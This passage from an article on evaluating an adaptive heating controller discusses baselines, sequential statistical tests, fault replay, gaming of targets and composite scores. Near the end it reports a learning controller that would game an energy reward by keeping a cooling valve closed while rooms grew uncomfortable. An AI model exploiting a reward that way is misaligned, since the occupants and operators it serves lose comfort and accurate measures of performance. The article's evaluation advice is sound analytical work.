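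The 95% averages two very different results. The controller passed two of the five lost-sensor scenarios and all 55 others. If half of real emergencies begin with a lost sensor, and these rates hold, the controller will end only about 70% of emergencies safely. The score also depends on how many scenarios of each kind the testers wrote. With 20 lost-sensor scenarios instead of five, the same controller would score about 84%.

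The engineers should first fix the response to lost sensors, then test it on new scenarios. They should also check the excursion records, because when a sensor fails, the controller can't log the excursions that sensor would have revealed.

### Choosing a baseline

Twelve excursions in a year may be good or bad for this building. To find out, the operator needs a baseline, and each of the four candidates suits a different decision:

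| Baseline | Decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version | Whether to keep an update | It usually ran in a different year, with different weather |
| Fixed controller | Whether an adaptive system is worth having | A badly tuned one is easy to beat |
| Human operation | Whether to automate | There are no overrides to compare |
| Same system, adaptation off | Whether the learning itself helps | The result depends on which parameters the engineers freeze |

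This operator has to decide whether to keep the adaptive controller, so the best comparison is with a well-tuned fixed controller, which is a realistic and cheaper alternative. Running the same system with adaptation off would help to explain any difference between the two.

The best fixed controller varies with the weather. *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (2026), a competition in controlling simulated buildings, supplies four hand-written controllers for reference. A simple on-off controller sets the low end of the published scores. A more elaborate controller that also adjusts the hot-water temperature sets the high end, except in hot and humid weather, when a controller that holds a single comfort range all day sets it.

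How well the fixed rules are tuned also affects the measured savings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that a learned controller used 9% and 13% less energy than fixed rules in two live trials. Engineers had improved those rules while preparing the sites, so the savings compared with an ordinary plant would probably be larger.

Some operators use a statistical model as the baseline, predicting how the building would have performed under its old controls. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, built one for a hotel as part of a self-learning control system. They fitted it only to days when the ordinary controls were running, to check results with "an instrument the system cannot touch". The model predicted the hotel's total energy use over 46 unseen days to within 0.07%. In another test period, it missed by 7.9% because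 the hotel had started using more energy in similar weather. An error of that size could hide a real saving or show one that didn't happen.

According to *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024), even the best building models often have errors of 15% or more, about as large as the savings researchers are looking for. Among the 12 trials it reviewed, cost savings averaged 15% in those that controlled whole buildings and used measured baselines, and 26% in those that simulated the baseline. Twelve trials are too few to prove that simulation caused the difference, but measured baselines are safer where the operator can get them.

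### Matching the exposure

Even a measured baseline can mislead if the two controllers faced different conditions. Suppose the building's previous version had nine excursions last year, against twelve this year, but last winter was milder:

| | Previous version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Excursions in very cold hours | 4 in 400 hours | 8 in 1,000 hours |
| Excursions in other hours | 5 in 8,360 hours | 4 in 7,760 hours |
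| Rate in very cold hours, per 1,000 | 10 | 8 |
| Rate in other hours, per 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The current version had more excursions than the previous one (12 compared with nine) but a lower rate in both kinds of weather. At the previous version's rates, this year's weather would have produced about 15. The difference between 15 and 12 could easily be chance, but the apparent deterioration from nine to 12 comes from the weather.

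Operating conditions match better when both controllers run in the same period. In the cooling trials, the learned controller and the fixed rules ran on alternate days for three months. The researchers discarded the two hours after each handover, compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and building load, and weighted the results by the time spent in each condition. By contrast, *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a house trial in which one advanced controller alternated with the baseline in the winter of 2022–23, but the other ran for 23 days in 2025, when the weather was different and the occupants' habits may have changed.

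Switching controllers daily suits measuring energy use better than recovery time, because a 30-hour excursion would pass from one controller to the other before it ended. For the heating controller, blocks of one or two weeks would work better, with each excursion attributed to the controller that was running when it began.

Controlling different rooms at the same time causes another problem, because heat moves between them. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) simulated five cold days in a building where an advanced controller ran one quarter of the floor area. The cost of heating that quarter fell by 18%, from $10.17 to $8.34. But the cooler rooms drew heat from the rest of the building, where costs rose by $1.21, so the true saving was $0.62, or 1.5% of the whole bill. Of 80 published field trials in commercial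 buildings, 46 did not control the whole building, and none of those 46 explicitly accounted for this heat flow.

### Replaying faults and staggering the introduction

Rare faults may never occur under both controllers, so engineers can run the same faults on both in a simulator. Suppose the fixed controller passes 54 of the 60 emergency scenarios and the adaptive one passes 57. Suppose also that the adaptive controller's three failures all involve lost sensors, and that the fixed controller passes those three but fails six others. The difference in total passes could easily be chance, but the operator has learned that switching to the fixed controller when a sensor fails may prevent all three failures.

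The replay has to supply causes, such as the outdoor temperature and the broken sensor, and let the simulator calculate the indoor temperature, because playing back the recorded indoor temperature would ignore the effect of each controller's actions. The simulator also has to get those effects right. Ali and colleagues first built a simulator that looked up similar moments in old records. For 26 of 45 units, it predicted that energy use would fall as the cooling valve opened, although the raw records showed the two rising together. They later dropped the simulator and trained the controller on recorded operation. So far the controller has run only in shadow mode, calculating valve positions without setting them. A shadow run can reveal bad suggestions, but not how long the building would take to recover from them.

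An operator with several buildings can introduce the new controller in stages. If two of 12 buildings switch each month, in random order, the buildings that haven't switched yet serve as the baseline for those that have, and a cold January affects both groups. Staging also limits the damage from a bad version, because the operator can stop after the first two buildings.

### Why frequent checking raises false alarms

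During staged introductions, operators are tempted to check the comparison every day and act as soon as it looks conclusive. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) shows a dashboard from a commercial testing service on which one version's "chance to beat baseline" rose above 95% even though the two versions were identical.

A standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the analyst looks once, at a time chosen in advance. As data arrive, chance pushes the measured difference up and down. Someone who checks often and stops at the first significant result is likely to stop at a peak. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the chance of at least one false alarm when two treatments are equally good:

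| Equally spaced checks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

Checking the heating comparison weekly for a year would thus give roughly a one-in-three chance of a false alarm. Pocock's remedy is a stricter threshold for each check, such as 1.06% for ten checks, but the analyst has to set the number of checks beforehand.

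### Tests that stay valid at every check

Anytime-valid tests remove that restriction. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains them through betting. A bettor starts with $1 and bets that the two controllers differ, in a game that is fair if they do not. The bettor's money at time t, written Eₜ, measures the evidence for a difference. If there is none, then

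$$P(E_t\ge 1/\alpha\ \text{at any time } t)\le\alpha$$

With α at 5%, a bettor who starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, always stopping at $20 would leave the bettor with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The analyst can therefore check the total as often as they like and raise an alarm when it reaches $20.

Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, developed a version for counts of events. Suppose an operator runs the new heating controller in a random half of a large group of buildings and the old one in the other half. If the controllers are equally good, the next excursion is equally likely to come from either half, even in a cold week when both have more. After n excursions, k of them under the new controller, the simplest form of the test gives

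$$E=\frac{2^n}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}}$$

If 10 of 12 excursions come from the new controller, E is only 4.8, although the difference would be significant in a standard test. If 11 of 12 do, E is 26 and the operator can stop. This method requires stronger evidence than a standard test because it lets the operator check the results as often as they like.

In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) simulated experiments with no real effect and checked the results 241 times as data accumulated. Standard tests gave a false alarm in about 35% of the simulations and anytime-valid tests in fewer than 5%. On real survey data, the standard method found 24 of 27 effects to be different from zero, and the anytime-valid method found 20. Netflix uses tests of this kind to stop faulty software releases automatically (*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments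 through Sequential Testing*, 2022).

An operator who watches all four measures has four chances of a false alarm. Raising the threshold for each measure from 20 to 80 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

### Choosing test cases as results arrive

The same mathematics lets testers follow up a suspicion. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) study audits in which the auditor chooses each new case after seeing earlier results. The auditor bets that a sizeable group of cases has a success rate below a target.

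For the heating controller, suppose the target is a 90% pass rate and the auditor bets that the rate for lost sensors is 60%. Each pass multiplies the evidence by 0.67 (0.6/0.9), and each failure multiplies it by 4 (0.4/0.1). The auditor draws new lost-sensor scenarios at random from a large set and gets a failure, a pass and two more failures. The evidence starts at 1 and moves to 4, 2.7, 10.7 and 42.7, so four new scenarios are enough to conclude that the controller misses the target. The three original failures do not count, because the auditor chose the bet after seeing them.

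Starting a new bet after every suspicion would bring back the problem of repeated checks. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by dividing the initial $1 among all possible starting points. In their simulations, an auditor who already knew where the weakness was could often prove it with 15 to 25 cases. Auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often missed real weaknesses and passed the system, so the value of a pass as evidence depends on how thoroughly the auditor searched.

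### How the measures affect one another

Improving one measure may make another worse. Suppose staff ended the five shortest excursions by overriding the heating controller. If a manager then asks for fewer overrides and staff wait two more hours each time to see whether the system recovers on its own, the building spends another 10 hours outside its limits. Staff also get less practice at taking over, which could leave them less prepared for an emergency.

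When the controller performs badly, restoring yesterday's parameters may be the quickest way to recover, but it can destroy evidence by overwriting the parameters that caused the trouble. The software should save the faulty parameters and recent sensor readings before it restores anything. If this takes a minute, recovery will take a minute longer, which is worthwhile in an office building. Where a minute's delay could cause harm, a separate recorder should save the data continuously.

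Frequent small recoveries can hide a growing risk. Suppose the boiler is slowly losing power and the controller compensates by opening the valves further. Each quarter the building has a few short excursions and recovers within an hour, but the valves have to open to 60% in the first quarter, then 70%, 82% and 95%. Recovery time looks stable while spare capacity falls from 40% to 5%, and the next severe cold spell may use up what is left. The operator should record how much capacity each recovery used as well as how long it took.

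### How targets distort the numbers

The risk of distortion grows when managers attach rewards or penalties to a measure. Each of the four can improve on paper without any improvement in the system:

| Measure | Distortion | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery time | Staff close incidents just before the deadline | Take times from sensors and look for a cluster just inside the limit |
| Audit completeness | Software fills empty fields with default values | Check a random sample against an independent record |
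| Tail-event preparedness | Testers add easy scenarios, or engineers tune the system to known ones | Fix the mix of scenarios and keep some secret |
| Override frequency | Managers discourage overrides or make the stop button harder to reach | Have experts judge a sample of decisions that nobody overrode |

In 2002 the UK government set a four-hour limit on stays in emergency departments, which at first applied to 90% of patients and by 2005 to 98%. *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care* recounts that critics accused hospitals of gaming the target, which in 2011 became one of several indicators on a dashboard. *Gaming New Zealand’s Emergency Department Target* describes how researchers looked for manipulated records under a six-hour limit. Among stays recorded as 360 to 369 minutes, about one in ten should be exactly 360. A much higher share suggests that staff adjusted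 the times to meet the target. The operator of the heating controller could run a similar check on recovery times.

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* shows how far audit records can differ from practice. In 45 operations at one hospital, the completion rate for safety-checklist items was 89% according to electronic records but 47% according to video. Staff may have ticked boxes out of habit rather than to meet a target, but an independent record reveals the gap in either case.

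A preparedness score is easy to distort. Adding 40 easy scenarios to the heating controller's 60 would raise its score from 95% to 97% without fixing the lost-sensor fault.

A learning controller can also exploit a target directly. Ali and colleagues found that rewarding their controller for using less energy than a set level would favour keeping the cooling valve closed even as rooms became uncomfortable, so they removed that bonus. An operator should similarly avoid training a controller on a measure they will later use to evaluate it.

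### A single score or separate results

Managers may ask for one number that combines all four measures. *Improving benchmarking by using an explicit framework*, a paper on children's healthcare, lists the advantages of such composites, which include easier communication and a simple way to follow progress. For the heating controller, an obvious composite is the average of four percentages:

| | This year | Next year |
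|---|---|---|
| Time within limits | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Movements with full log entries | 96% | 100% |
| Emergency scenarios passed | 95% | 90% |
| Decisions not overridden | 99% | 100% |
| **Average** | **97.3%** | **97.3%** |

Next year's controller gets the same composite score even though it fails in twice as many emergencies, because nobody overrides it any more. The composite counts the lack of overrides as an improvement, but it may not be one.

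Different weights would change the score, but any choice is open to dispute. Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos (2018), in *The problem with composite indicators*, point out that equal weights need justifying as much as any others. They cite simulations in which about 30% of US hospitals would change their official star rating from one year to the next by chance alone. Missing data can distort the ratings further. Specialist hospitals report fewer measures, and 87% of them received four or five stars in 2015, compared with 28% of all hospitals. In ZTGuard's composite, a single missing log entry counted three times.

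Averages are especially poor at showing rare, severe failures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) calculate an overall score for AI agents from consistency, robustness and predictability, but report safety separately. They explain that an agent could behave safely 99% of the time, cause catastrophic harm in the other 1%, and still have a good average.

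The four results for a single controller, with their intervals, fit in a small table, so combining them into a composite score saves almost no effort and loses the detail an engineer needs. A composite score is more useful to someone who manages 200 buildings and has to decide which to inspect first. That person should set a minimum for each measure before calculating any average, and inspect every building that falls below any minimum.
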